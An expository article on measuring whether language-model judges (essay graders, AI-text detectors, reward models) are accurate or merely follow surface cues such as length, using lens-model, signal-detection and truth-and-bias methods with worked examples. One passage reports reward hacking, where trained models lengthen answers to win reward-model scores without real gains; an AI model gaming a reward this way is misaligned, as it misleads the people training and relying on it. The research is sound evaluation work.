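# Separating accuracy from reliance on surface cues in machine judgements

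## Why agreement with the true answer does not show how a judge reached it

Teachers mark essays and editors rank submissions. Language models now do a lot of this kind of work too, such as grading essays, picking the better of two answers and flagging text that a machine may have written. The usual way to check such a judge is to measure how well its judgements agree with the right answers. But a judge can reach high agreement either by registering the quality it is supposed to assess or by following some easily visible feature, such as length, that happens to go with that quality in the material at hand. Psychologists began to study this difference in human judges around the middle of the twentieth century, and researchers on language models have since adopted their tools and added others.

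### The terms, in the case of essay grading

A model that grades school essays is a *judge*, a term that covers both people and machines. Each essay has a *true value*, its actual writing quality. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers record a *gold label* to stand in for it, usually a mark that several human raters agreed on or the average of their marks. Gold labels may contain errors. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) compared scores from five openly available models with human consensus scores on three collections of essays. They acknowledge that having a single reference score per essay makes it hard to separate a model's error from legitimate disagreement among raters.

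A *surface cue* is an observable feature of an item that may correlate with the quality being judged but is not that quality itself. Length has long been the standard example. Education Week (1995) described an essay-grading program by Ellis Page that could not read an essay as a teacher does, but picked out measurable features that go along with what human raters look for. Page called these features "proxes" because they approximate the intrinsic values, which he called "trins". Length could serve as a prox because raters tended to give longer essays higher scores.

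Three quantities describe how a cue such as length relates to an essay's true value and to the judge's mark. *Cue validity* is the strength of the cue's association with the true value in a set of essays. *Cue use* is the strength of its association with the judge's marks, whatever the reason. *Cue reliance* is how much a mark would change if only the length changed. Use and reliance are easy to confuse. If better essays tend to be longer, a judge that never responds to length will still give longer essays higher marks on average.

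A model's scores can correlate less with essay length than human scores do simply because the model tracks the human scores imperfectly. In ASAP 2.0, a collection of 24,728 essays by American pupils, Kucia and colleagues found that word count correlated .71 with human scores and .47 with the scores of Llama-3.1-70B. They infer that the model is less sensitive to length than the human raters and keeps closer to the marking criteria, but the lower correlation does not show this. If a model's scores correlate .6 with the human scores and its errors are unrelated to length, its scores will correlate .6 × .71, or about .43, with word count.

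On ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, the order reverses, with length correlating at .18 with the human scores and .33 with the model's. If the model's scores were related to length only through the human scores, the same arithmetic would cap their correlation with length at .18. So the model's scores also reflect either length itself or something correlated with length that the human scores miss. We can't determine which from these correlations.

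### Two graders with the same accuracy

A small numerical example makes the difficulty exact. Let T stand for the quality of an essay and L for its length, both on a standard scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and let them correlate .5. That correlation is the cue validity of length. Two graders produce marks J by different rules:

- Grader A: J = .4T + .4L + noise, where the noise has variance .52.
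- Grader B: J = .6T + noise, where the noise has variance .64.

In both cases the noise is unrelated to quality and length. Grader A's marks have variance .4² + .4² + 2(.4)(.4)(.5) + .52 = .16 + .16 + .16 + .52 = 1. Grader B's have variance .36 + .64 = 1. Because all variances are 1, each correlation equals the corresponding covariance. The correlation between marks and quality is .4 + (.4 × .5) = .60 for grader A and .60 for grader B. This correlation between judgements and true values is called the judge's *achievement*, and it is the same for both graders.

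| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with quality (achievement) | .60 | .60 |
| Correlation with length (cue use) | .60 | .30 |
| Change in mark when length alone rises by one standard deviation (cue reliance) | .40 | 0 |

In ASAP 2.0, one standard deviation of essay length is about 150 words. A pupil who padded an essay with 150 worthless words would gain 0.4 standard deviations in marks from grader A and nothing from grader B. Grader B's marks still have a .30 correlation with length, but only because good essays tend to be longer.

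If quality, length and noise all follow normal distributions, neither a correlation nor any other statistic computed from the marks and true values alone can distinguish the two graders, because the joint distribution of those values is the same for both. To tell the graders apart, a researcher has to record length or alter it. In *Assessing Accuracy and Cue Utilization in AI Judgments*, a conference talk on how language models judge people and situations, Petrasch similarly warns that merely correlating a model's judgements with a human criterion may lead to wrong conclusions.

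### Three things that people call accuracy

Achievement measures how well a judge tracks differences between items, but not whether its marks are too high or too low overall. If grader B marked every essay one point lower, the correlation between its marks and essay quality would still be .60.

Getting the average level right is therefore a separate accomplishment, usually measured by the mean signed error, which is the average of the judge's mark minus the gold label. When Kucia and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B a full rubric for the content of essays in DREsS, a third collection, its marks averaged only .02 above the human ones on a scale from 1 to 5, because errors in the two directions cancelled out. The typical mark was still .72 away from the human mark. With a short prompt, the same model marked grammar on ELLIPSE about a full point too low. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating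 such offsets on a small set of human-marked essays and correcting for them, and on ELLIPSE five essays were usually enough to detect an offset. This is a sensible way to correct the level, but it does not reduce reliance on cues, because subtracting a constant from all of grader A's marks leaves padded essays with the same advantage.

The third kind of accuracy concerns judges that sort items into two classes, such as AI-written and human-written texts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, supposes that every item gives the judge some amount of evidence and that the judge answers "AI" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, the *criterion*. Two rates then describe the judge's performance. The hit rate H is the share of AI texts that it calls AI, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of human texts that it calls AI. From these come a measure of *sensitivity*,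 the distance between the two classes on the evidence scale in standard deviations, and a measure of where the criterion lies relative to the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. A negative c means the judge is lenient and tends to answer "AI".

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through an example in which the evidence has a mean of 0 for one class and 2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and the judge says yes when the evidence is above 0.5. The first row below shows this example. The other two rows apply the same formulas to a stricter detector and to a weaker but neutral one. The share of correct answers assumes equal numbers of AI and human texts.

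| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | .933 | .309 | .81 | 2.00 | −.50 |
| Strict | .691 | .067 | .81 | 2.00 | +.50 |
| Neutral, less sensitive | .812 | .188 | .81 | 1.77 | 0 |

All three get 81% right. The lenient detector wrongly flags almost a third of the human writers, and the strict one about a fifteenth. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real pair of this kind, from a benchmark that tests whether a language model calls an external tool when it needs one. The models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini were about equally good at telling examples that needed the tool from those that didn't, with balanced accuracies of .65 and .64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many that didn't need it.

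A lenient criterion cannot by itself push sensitivity below chance, because lowering the threshold raises hits and false alarms together. If the evidence carries no information, the two rates are equal at any threshold. With the threshold one standard deviation below the mean, for example, both are .84 and d′ is zero. The share of correct answers can still be very low. A detector that calls every text AI-written is right 10% of the time when a tenth of the texts are AI-written, but its sensitivity is still zero. Sensitivity is negative only when human texts on the whole give more evidence of being AI-written than AI texts do.

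The argument assumes that the evidence has the same spread in both classes. Stanislaw and Todorov note that when the spreads differ, d′ varies with the criterion, and a very lenient judge can then show a negative d′ for that reason alone. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting graded answers and, across pairs with one text from each class, calculating how often the AI text gets the higher rating. This share does not depend on a threshold, and chance is .50.

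Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used graded answers to study how language models judge the authorship of German texts. In a pilot, four commercial models each called at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages AI. Their hit rates were all low, but their confidence ratings differed. Given pairs of one AI-written and one human-written message, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the two correctly in .69 to .90 of cases, depending on the prompt, and GPT-5.4-mini in only .20 to .34. Claude had usable evidence but applied a very strict criterion for calling a message AI, while GPT-5.4-mini's evidence pointed the wrong way.

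The main study found the same inversion in several smaller open models. The post-trained version of Gemma 3 12B, which is tuned to act as an assistant, had a d′ of −.81 on the chat messages, equivalent to rating the human text as more AI-like in about 72 of 100 mixed pairs. Neither sampling error nor a judge mixing up the two responses, the causes Stanislaw and Todorov give for negative values, explains this case well. The inversion persisted under three wordings of the prompt. Laubrock also found that most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and low readability as signs of AI authorship, although the AI messages in this set used verbs more than the human ones did, so these models were using cues in the wrong direction.

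Signal detection theory separates a judge's evidence from its readiness to say yes, but it does not identify where the evidence comes from. Suppose graders A and B pass every essay with a mark above the mean. If marks and quality are normally distributed, both graders pass about 70% of the essays of above-average quality and about 30% of the rest, so they have the same d′ and criterion as well as the same correlation.

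### Why the source of the agreement matters

The first concern with graders is fairness to writers with an unusual style. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models marked essays in informal or non-native English lower than humans did. The penalty was severe, and it did not appear in the same way for mathematics and programming, where answers are plainly right or wrong. In *MMReview* (2025), a benchmark for automated peer review, models tended to give longer manuscripts higher scores, out of line with human reviewers. Pupils or authors who learn that a grader relies on length can raise their scores by writing more.

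The same concern is more acute for reward models, judges that score another model's answers during training. Developers fit a reward model to people's preferences and then adjust the other model so that its answers score higher. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models have correlated with response length independently of content quality since this method was first used in language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gives rank correlations of about .27 to .37 between reward and length for three eight-billion-parameter reward models. Taken alone, these figures measure cue use, and grader B, which does not rely on length, would fall within that range. But reliance determines the outcome of training, because training can lengthen answers without improving them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this outcome, in which longer responses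 reliably earn higher scores without a matching gain in helpfulness or accuracy.

When a detector of machine-written text relies on the wrong cue, a student or journalist may be falsely accused. The cues are also unstable. Laubrock trained classifiers on the internal states of Gemma 3 models as they processed newspaper texts, where AI and human writing separated well. Applied unchanged to chat messages, the classifiers ranked them in the wrong order. A high score on the newspaper texts would not have revealed this problem.

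Researchers have four main ways of telling accuracy from reliance on cues, and they start from different ideas of what accuracy is:

- The lens model, which *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies to language models and organisations, treats a judgement as a weighted sum of cues and asks whether the judge's weights match what the cues are worth.
- Regression methods predict the judgement from the true value and the cue together, and read the two weights as separate pulls on the judge.
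- Experimental methods change the cue, hold the quality fixed and watch the verdict, since a judge may be able to identify a cue without its having much effect on the decision, a gap that *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) measures directly.
- Tests across environments count as accuracy only the agreement that survives when the relation between cue and quality changes.

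## Accuracy as the use of valid cues: the lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik held that a judge never observes the truth directly but infers it from cues, each imperfectly correlated with the true value. An examiner assessing an essay's quality has only the words on the page, and a physician estimating how long a patient will live has only test results and tissue samples. Brunswik pictured this as a lens, in which the true value scatters into many cues and the judge gathers them into a single judgement. On this view, a judge is accurate to the extent that its reliance on each cue matches the cue's validity, meaning how well the cue predicts the true value.

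If every judgement rests on cues, a grader that detects quality also relies on cues. It uses better cues than length, or weights its cues better.

A low correlation between judgements and true values can have several causes. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, use a study by Einhorn as an example. Three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and their judgements had practically no correlation (−.001) with how many months the patients survived. The slides may have contained little information about survival, or they may have been informative but the pathologists gave weight to the wrong features or weighed them differently from one slide to the next. The lens model measures each of these possibilities separately.

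### The lens model equation

Hursch, Hammond and Hursch put Brunswik's picture into statistical form in 1964, and Tucker rewrote their result later that year in the form that researchers still use. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set it out as follows. A researcher records the same k cues, X₁ to X_k, for every item and fits two regressions, one for the true value T and one for the judgement J:

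T = b₁X₁ + … + b_kX_k + e_T

J = w₁X₁ + … + w_kX_k + e_J

The weights b describe what the cues are worth in this set of items, and the weights w describe how the judgements vary with them. Write T̂ and Ĵ for the predictions that the regressions make from the cues, and put T and J on a scale with variance 1. Least-squares regression leaves errors that have no correlation with any of the cues. They therefore have no correlation with T̂ or Ĵ either, since both predictions are weighted sums of those cues. This leaves only two sources of covariance between true values and judgements:

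r_a = cov(T̂, Ĵ) + cov(e_T, e_J)

A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of T̂ is R_e, the multiple correlation of the cues with the true value, and that of e_T is √(1 − R_e²). For the judgements, the corresponding values are R_s and √(1 − R_s²). Putting these in gives the lens model equation:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is achievement.
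- R_e is the predictability of the environment, or how well the recorded cues could predict the true value if somebody weighted them in the best way.
- R_s is the judge's consistency, or how well the recorded cues predict the judgements.
- G is matching, the correlation between T̂ and Ĵ. It is 1 when the judge weights the cues in the same proportions as the environment does, and negative when the judge on the whole uses them the wrong way round.
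- C is the correlation between the two sets of errors. Karelaia and Hogarth note that it can differ from zero if the researcher has left out a cue or if the judge uses cues in a nonlinear way.

The product G·R_e·R_s is the part of achievement that the recorded cues account for, called the modelled part here. The rest, which depends on C, is the unmodelled part.

The equation is an identity, so it holds in any set of data. Researchers can still misinterpret its terms. Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, describe R_s as the reliability with which a judge reaches the same decision from the same information. But a language model that always gives the same essay the same mark would still have an R_s well below 1 if its marks depended on features that nobody had recorded.

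### What the equation gives for the two graders

Suppose that a researcher studying graders A and B records length and nothing else. With a single cue, R_e is simply the cue validity of length, .50 for both graders, and R_s is the cue use, .60 for grader A and .30 for grader B. Since quality and marks both rise with length, T̂ and Ĵ are both positive multiples of it and G is 1. The achievement of .60 then divides as follows:

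- Grader A: (1 × .50 × .60) + (.43 × .87 × .80) = .30 + .30
- Grader B: (1 × .50 × .30) + (.54 × .87 × .95) = .15 + .45

The equation distinguishes the graders, which their achievement alone could not. But it counts a quarter of grader B's achievement as use of length, even though B's rule ignores length, so R_s measures cue use rather than cue reliance.

A follower of Brunswik would reply that one recorded cue is too few. Grader B can't respond to quality itself, so its marks must depend on other cues, such as the clarity of the argument, that the researcher failed to record. Suppose the researcher adds enough of these to raise R_e to .90, and that the noise in the graders' marks has nothing to do with them. Nothing about the graders has changed, but the numbers have:

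| | A, length only | B, length only | A, many cues | B, many cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_e | .50 | .50 | .90 | .90 |
| R_s | .60 | .30 | .67 | .54 |
| G | 1.00 | 1.00 | .87 | 1.00 |
| C | .43 | .54 | .24 | .31 |
| Modelled part | .30 | .15 | .52 | .49 |
| Unmodelled part | .30 | .45 | .08 | .11 |
| Achievement | .60 | .60 | .60 | .60 |

The modelled part of grader B's achievement rose from .15 to .49 because the researcher measured more cues. The split between the modelled and unmodelled parts therefore depends on which cues the researcher measured, and it doesn't show how much of a judge's accuracy comes from surface cues and how much from real insight.

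The graders do differ in G when the longer list of cues is used. G can reveal that a judge gives a cue too much weight only when there are many cues, because with a single cue it can only be 1 or −1. Grader B weights all the cues in proportion to how well they predict quality, while grader A gives length more weight than it warrants once the other cues are included, so A's G falls to .87. In Brunswik's terms, this overweighting is grader A's flaw. A's achievement is still no lower than B's in this example, because A's marks also contain less noise.

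None of these numbers describes the steps a grader takes to reach a mark. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (2026) criticises the researchers who built on Brunswik's work on these grounds, because they mainly studied achievement although they claimed to capture the process of adjustment behind it.

### How well people use cues

Psychologists have applied the equation to physicians, loan officers, teachers, weather forecasters and many students. The largest synthesis is Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment*, whose published version (2008) covers 249 task environments from 86 papers. The averages below come from the 2007 working version, which used a slightly different set of 259 environments from 78 papers. On average, each environment had 19 participants who made 88 judgements each, and the total was almost 320,000 judgements.

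Kaufmann and colleagues were more selective. They wanted to know how people judge in ordinary working life, where feedback is rare, so they excluded studies in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task. This left 31 studies with 49 tasks and 1,055 participants. They calculated the average correlations twice, first correcting only for sampling error, then also correcting for problems such as unreliable measurement.

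| Average | Achievement | G | R_s | R_e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth, working version | .55 | .81 | .80 | .79 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, corrected for sampling error | .39 | .63 | .77 | .73 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, further corrections | .45 | .77 | .85 | .81 |

Excluding learning studies probably explains part of the gap in achievement, since Karelaia and Hogarth included them and used the last block of trials, after the participants had practised. The further corrections deserve some caution because Kaufmann and colleagues had no reliability figures for the judges in education, psychology and the miscellaneous tasks, and assumed a value of .90.

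Both syntheses suggest that people use cues fairly well but could use them better. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, a judge with perfect matching and perfect consistency would have reached an average achievement of about .79, compared with the actual .55. Across environments, achievement correlated more strongly with matching (.77) than with consistency (.52) or predictability (.40). Matching (G) averaged .88 with two or three cues and .71 with more than three. The predictability of the environment made almost no difference to matching or consistency.

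Matching also helps to explain where experts fail. Kaufmann and colleagues found the lowest achievement in psychology, at .22, and the highest in business, at .50. Several of the tasks given to the psychology experts involved predicting violence by patients or prisoners. The cues predicted the outcomes well (R_e = .80) and these experts used them consistently (R_s = .85), but in the wrong way (G = .17). These figures come from only four tasks. Across all domains, experts did no better than students, with an achievement of .37 against .40 before the further corrections.

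The unmodelled part looks small in this literature, but we should not assume it is small for language models that grade essays. Karelaia and Hogarth report an average C of .05, and Kaufmann and colleagues left C out of their analysis because earlier work had found it to be small. However, many of the experimental papers gave no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for those. They also found that C averaged .03 when the experimenter gave the judges a list of cue values, and .13 when the judges had to find the cues themselves. A model that reads an essay also has to find the cues itself. For graders A and B, with length as the only recorded cue, leaving out C would discard half of A's achievement and three quarters of B's.

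#### Replacing the judge by a formula

A practical use of the lens model shows how far its idea of accuracy departs from a contrast between truth and cues. Once a researcher has a judge's weights, a formula can apply them to new items without the judge, which psychologists call *bootstrapping*. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give the gain in accuracy as G·R_e − r_a, because the formula keeps the judge's matching but is perfectly consistent.

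In Karelaia and Hogarth's averages, the formulas reach .64 and the people they copy reach .55. Kaufmann and Wittmann examined 35 studies and also found that the formulas generally did better, though their advantage was clearer where the true outcome was objective. So a rule that uses only cues can be more accurate than the person who looked at the case. Kaufmann and colleagues put the gain at .07 after correcting for sampling error and at .23 after further corrections, but the .23 compares a corrected value for the formulas (.62) with an uncorrected one for the people (.39). Against the corrected human achievement of .45, the gain would be .17.

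Whether a formula does better than the grader it models depends on which cues it includes. A formula for either grader that used only length would have an achievement of .50, lower than the grader's own .60. With the longer list of cues, the formula for grader A would reach .78 and the formula for grader B .90. Both formulas would beat the graders because they leave out the noise in the graders' judgements, and B's would do better than A's because B weights the cues correctly.

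### Language models that judge court cases and loans

*Whose Alignment?* compares the weights directly instead of using the full equation. It examines whether a language model that takes over an organisation's decisions uses the same considerations as the organisation did, so the gold label is a past decision, not an independent truth. The method uses logistic regression to estimate a set of cue weights for each, then calculates the cosine similarity of the two sets, which is 1 when the weights are proportional, 0 when they are orthogonal and −1 when they are opposite.

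Cosine similarity between two judges' cue weights resembles G, but unlike G, it does not depend on how the cues correlate across items. If one judge goes by the number of words in an essay and another by the number of pages, the cosine is near 0 because their weights fall on different cues. Their predictions nearly coincide, though, so G is near 1.

The first set of decisions covered 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases about the right to a fair trial, half of which ended in a finding of violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case for 45 cues, such as delay or access to counsel, and ten language models then decided the cases. The similarity between the weights the models gave the cues and the court's weights ranged from −.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to +.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. A weakness of the design was that GPT-5.4-mini had also coded the cues, but Grok 4.1 Fast, which had not, scored almost as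 high.

Similarity and accuracy correlated at .85 across the ten models and three prompting conditions. We would expect this from the lens model equation, because achievement rises with matching when predictability and consistency stay the same.

The same kind of analysis showed where the models failed on the second set, 1,000 credit decisions from a German dataset. On a balanced subset of 600 cases, the five models tested were right between 44% and 54% of the time. The cues were informative (R_e was adequate), since a regression on them got 71.5% right. The models also used the cues consistently (R_s was high), since the cues predicted their decisions with an area under the curve of .91 to .94, where .50 is chance. The failure was in matching, as the similarity between the models' cue weights and the weights that predicted the outcomes lay between −.25 and +.06.

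Karelaia and Hogarth found that the feedback that helps human judges most is information about how the cues relate to the outcome. *Whose Alignment?* includes a similar test, in which the models received a description of the organisation's weights before each case. For the court cases, this raised the similarity of GPT-5.4-nano by .91 and that of Claude Haiku 4.5 by .68. For the credit cases, all five models moved towards the bank's weights, but none got above +.21.

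It is not obvious that they should have matched the bank's past decisions perfectly. Those decisions gave a person's sex and marital status a relative weight of .16 and foreign-worker status .13, about as much as housing or length of employment, and a perfect match would have reproduced these weights. The lens model measures how well judgements fit whatever is used as the true value. When that is a record of human decisions, a judge that shares the prejudices of the people who made them is rated as a good one.

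### A second lens inside the model

Laubrock applied the lens model to the judgements of authorship described earlier, using 300 German chat messages cut to 25 words each. The cues were 34 properties of the text, including readability, word frequency and sentence structure. They predicted whether a message was AI-written with an R_e of .56. This overstates how well the cues predict authorship, because with only 300 messages, 34 irrelevant properties would reach a multiple correlation of about .34 by chance. When Laubrock fitted the weights on some of the messages and tested them on others, R_e was .40.

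Matching (G) was negative for most of the models after post-training, at −.49 for Gemma 3 4B, −.58 for Gemma 3 12B, −.57 for Apertus and −.61 for Qwen3, all in cross-validation. The modelled part of their achievement was therefore negative. During post-training, Gemma 3 12B began to treat long words as a sign of AI authorship; the correlation between average word length and the answer "AI" rose from −.04 to +.24. Qwen3 already had a G of −.53 before post-training. By contrast, OLMo 2's G reached +.37 after post-training.

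A second example used 1,600 hotel reviews, half by real guests and half by people paid by researchers to invent a stay. Fifteen cues predicted which reviews were genuine with an R_e of .56, or .55 in cross-validation. After post-training, all the models examined judged long, detailed reviews to be genuine, although length of this kind had almost no validity (.03). They did not use the most valid single cue, the use of "I" and "we", which had an absolute correlation of .33. Post-training had no uniform effect on matching here, which fell from .83 to .26 in Gemma 3 4B and rose from .17 to .53 in Qwen3.

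#### Reading the internal states

A negative G doesn't show whether a human judge missed the valid cues or noticed them and drew the wrong conclusion. Researchers can look inside a language model, so Laubrock splits the judge's side of the lens into two stages. The model first turns the text's cues into internal states (*encoding*), then turns those states into an answer (*readout*).

Laubrock used *probes* to examine encoding. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers at each position in each layer. A probe is a simple classifier, here a logistic regression, that learns from labelled examples to predict a text's author from those numbers. Laubrock tested every probe on texts from sources absent from its training data, so that it could not succeed by recognising a topic.

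Laubrock again used graded judgements for the answers, this time the difference in log probability between the two answer words, averaged over both orders of naming them. He calculated d′ from how well this difference ranked the texts. The table shows the probes and the answers on three kinds of German text. The ranges cover six models before (base) and after post-training, with the same prompt.

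| | Probes, median d′ | Answers, base models | Answers, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −.68 to −.05 | −.81 to +.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −.36 to +.60 | −1.01 to +.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −.12 to +1.64 | −.49 to +.68 |

The probes separated the two classes well in every model, but the models' answers mostly did not. A probe is trained on the correct labels, which the model does not have, so its success shows only that someone with the labels could extract the information, not that the model knew who wrote the texts. The information is also not deep, since a classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, higher than the median probe. The comparison does rule out the possibility that the valid cues were lost before the model could use them.

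Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by .34 on average across the six model families, with a 95% confidence interval for the change from −.56 to −.11. Each base model was compared with its post-trained version on each kind of text, and d′ dropped in 14 of these 18 comparisons. The average change was similar when Laubrock reworded the prompt (−.29 over three versions), but only eight of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with all three wordings. In the models whose developers had released intermediate versions, most of the change occurred during *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example conversations.

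Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt reliably raised d′ on the chat messages in eight of 11 cases. The models' errors therefore came partly from linking cues to the wrong authors, which examples could correct. But the post-trained models still did worse than their base versions in all five comparisons that Laubrock could make.

To test whether post-training changed the encoding or the readout, Laubrock copied internal states from one version of a model into the other while both processed the same prompt. In Apertus, the base model had a d′ of +.43 on the textbook summaries and the fine-tuned model had −.04. Halfway up the network, swapping the states at the positions of the text itself made almost no difference. Swapping the states at the positions after the text, where the question appears, transferred the whole effect: the base model fell to −.42 and the fine-tuned model rose to +.41.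 OLMo 2 showed the same pattern at this depth. In the lower layers of Apertus, however, the states at the text positions did carry part of the difference, so the change was mainly but not entirely in the readout.

#### Negated statements

Post-training can also improve the readout. Laubrock ran the same comparison on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", each paired with a false counterpart. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, which corresponds to a d′ of 4.54, the highest value possible with this number of statements. The answers of the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models had a d′ of only .80 and −.88, but these values rose to 3.36 and 4.54 after supervised fine-tuning.

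Laubrock trained a further probe on plain statements without a "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In both base models it ranked them in the wrong order, because it had picked up whether the city and the country belong together. The models' answers may have gone wrong by following the same cue, which is perfectly valid for plain statements but points to the wrong answer whenever the statement is negated.

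The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered correctly, so they had no room to improve. Qwen3 stayed at 4.54, while OLMo 3 dropped to 3.80.

Laubrock suggests that the direction of the change depends on whether the training data contain valid examples of the judgement. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data included 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but a search found none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Apertus's data showed the same contrast. This fits the explanation but can't establish it, because the search could have missed unusually worded requests and the data differed in many other ways. Laubrock later tested the idea in a separate training study.

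The authorship results are based on little text: 61 human chat messages, and newspaper segments from only 14 articles. Other researchers can't check the results on the same texts, because the students had not yet been asked whether their messages could be published, the newspaper texts were confidential, and the textbook summaries were under copyright. All six models were small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may not judge below chance. The statements about cities are public, so anyone can repeat that part of the work. A successful repetition would confirm that a model can fail to use information in its internal states when it answers, but not that post-training makes models worse at recognising AI-written text.

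## Truth and cues as two pulls on one judgement: regression methods

The lens model predicts judgements from cues alone. A second group of methods puts the true value into the same regression as the cue. For essay grades, this regression estimates the weight of length by comparing equally good essays, and the weight of quality by comparing equally long ones.

### The truth-and-bias model

The social psychologists Tessa West and David Kenny gave this approach a general form in *The Truth and Bias Model of Judgment* (2011). Their basic equation is:

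J = b₀ + tT + bB + E

J is the judgement, T the true value, B a variable that may bias the judgement, and E whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Before fitting the equation, the researcher subtracts the mean of the true values from J, T and B. The equation then gives three results:

- b₀ is the *directional bias*, a general tendency to judge too high or too low.
- t is the *truth force*, or how much the judgement rises with the true value when B stays the same.
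- b is the *bias force*, or how much the judgement rises with B when the true value stays the same. When B is a surface cue, this is the *cue force*.

West and Kenny treat truth and bias as two forces that pull on a judgement at the same time. A judge can respond strongly to both or to neither, so a strong bias force doesn't imply a weak truth force.

An invented example shows how the three results fit together. Men estimate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how close their partners feel to them. The partners' own answers are the true values, and the men's own feelings of closeness are the possible bias. The partners' answers average 5.0, the men's own feelings average 5.5 and their estimates average 5.4, so the men overestimate by .40 on average. If the bias force is .5, their own feelings account for .5 × (5.5 − 5.0) = .25 of this error. The remaining .15 is directional bias. Subtracting the mean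 of the true values from all three variables makes it possible to separate the two parts.

The calculation also requires all three variables to be in the same units. With J and T on one scale, a truth force of 1 means that a one-point difference in true values goes with a one-point difference in judgements. If a researcher standardised J and T separately, both means would become zero and the results would no longer show the directional bias.

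Essay length isn't measured in marks, so the researcher can instead subtract the average length from each length. The directional bias is then the mean signed error. But the cue force is now in marks per word, so the researcher has to choose a common scale before comparing its size with that of the truth force. For graders A and B, that scale is the standard deviation.

All three results may vary between groups of items or judges. West and Kenny call a variable that changes them a *moderator*. To compare essays by learners of English (M = 1) with other essays (M = 0), a researcher would extend the equation:

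J = b₀ + tT + bB + m₁M + m₂MT + m₃MB + E

A negative m₁ means that the learners receive lower marks than others for essays of average quality and length. A negative m₂ means that their marks depend less on quality, and a positive m₃ means that their marks depend more on length. A grader could give both groups the same marks at average quality and length and still reward padding in only one of them.

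### Direct and indirect accuracy

In the truth-and-bias model, a bias can make judgements more accurate. A man who assumes that his partner feels as he does will often be right if partners tend to feel alike. Let a be the slope from a regression of the biasing variable on the true value. Total accuracy, the slope from a regression of the judgement on the true value alone, then has two parts:

total accuracy = t + a·b

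Taking the covariance of both sides of the basic equation with T gives cov(J, T) = t·var(T) + b·cov(B, T). Dividing by var(T) gives the total accuracy, t + a·b, where a is the slope cov(B, T)/var(T). The first part, t, is *direct accuracy*. The second part, a·b, is *indirect accuracy*, which comes from following something correlated with the truth. If a is .4 among the couples, the truth force t is .3 and b is .5, the men's total accuracy is .3 + (.4 × .5) = .5, and two fifths of it comes from assuming that their partners feel as they do.

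For graders A and B, all variances are 1, so total accuracy equals achievement and a equals the cue validity of length, .5:

- Grader A: .4 + (.5 × .4) = .4 + .2 = .60
- Grader B: .6 + (.5 × 0) = .6 + 0 = .60

The result does not depend on the units of the cue. If essay length has a standard deviation of 150 words, as in ASAP 2.0, an essay one standard deviation better is on average 75 words longer. Grader A adds .4 ÷ 150 of a standard deviation per word, so the indirect part is again 75 × .4 ÷ 150 = .20.

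Indirect accuracy can also be negative. A third hypothetical grader penalises length, using the rule J = .7T − .2L + noise, where the noise has variance .61. Its achievement is .7 − .1 = .60, the same as the others'. Its marks still correlate +.15 with length, because better essays tend to be longer and the penalty only partly offsets this. A researcher who looked at cue use alone would conclude that this grader slightly favours long essays.

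### Why the two decompositions disagree

With length as the only recorded cue, the lens model and the truth-and-bias model divide the same achievement differently.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Lens model: part that length accounts for | .30 | .15 |
| Lens model: the rest | .30 | .45 |
| Truth-and-bias model: indirect accuracy | .20 | 0 |
| Truth-and-bias model: direct accuracy | .40 | .60 |
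| Achievement | .60 | .60 |

The lens model starts from cue use, which has two sources. The grader may respond to length, which contributes b, or it may respond to quality, which goes with length and contributes a·t. Multiplying their sum by the cue validity gives the lens model's figure:

a(b + a·t) = a·b + a²·t

So the lens model's part for length exceeds indirect accuracy by a²·t, which is .25 × .4 = .10 for grader A and .25 × .6 = .15 for grader B. All of grader B's .15 comes from its response to quality.

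Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The lens model measures how much of the agreement comes from differences that length can predict. The truth-and-bias model measures the effect of length with quality held fixed, so it is the relevant one for whether padding an essay would earn a higher mark. In this example, its cue force (.4 and 0) matches each grader's cue reliance exactly because the rules contain only quality, length and unrelated noise. The two would no longer match if the rules also included an unrecorded cue correlated with length, or if the gold label contained errors.

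According to West and Kenny, the lens model assumes that cues account for all of a judge's accuracy, whereas the truth-and-bias model lets researchers test that assumption. Its truth force measures how much accuracy remains after controlling for the recorded cues. If the truth force falls to zero, those cues explain all of the judge's accuracy.

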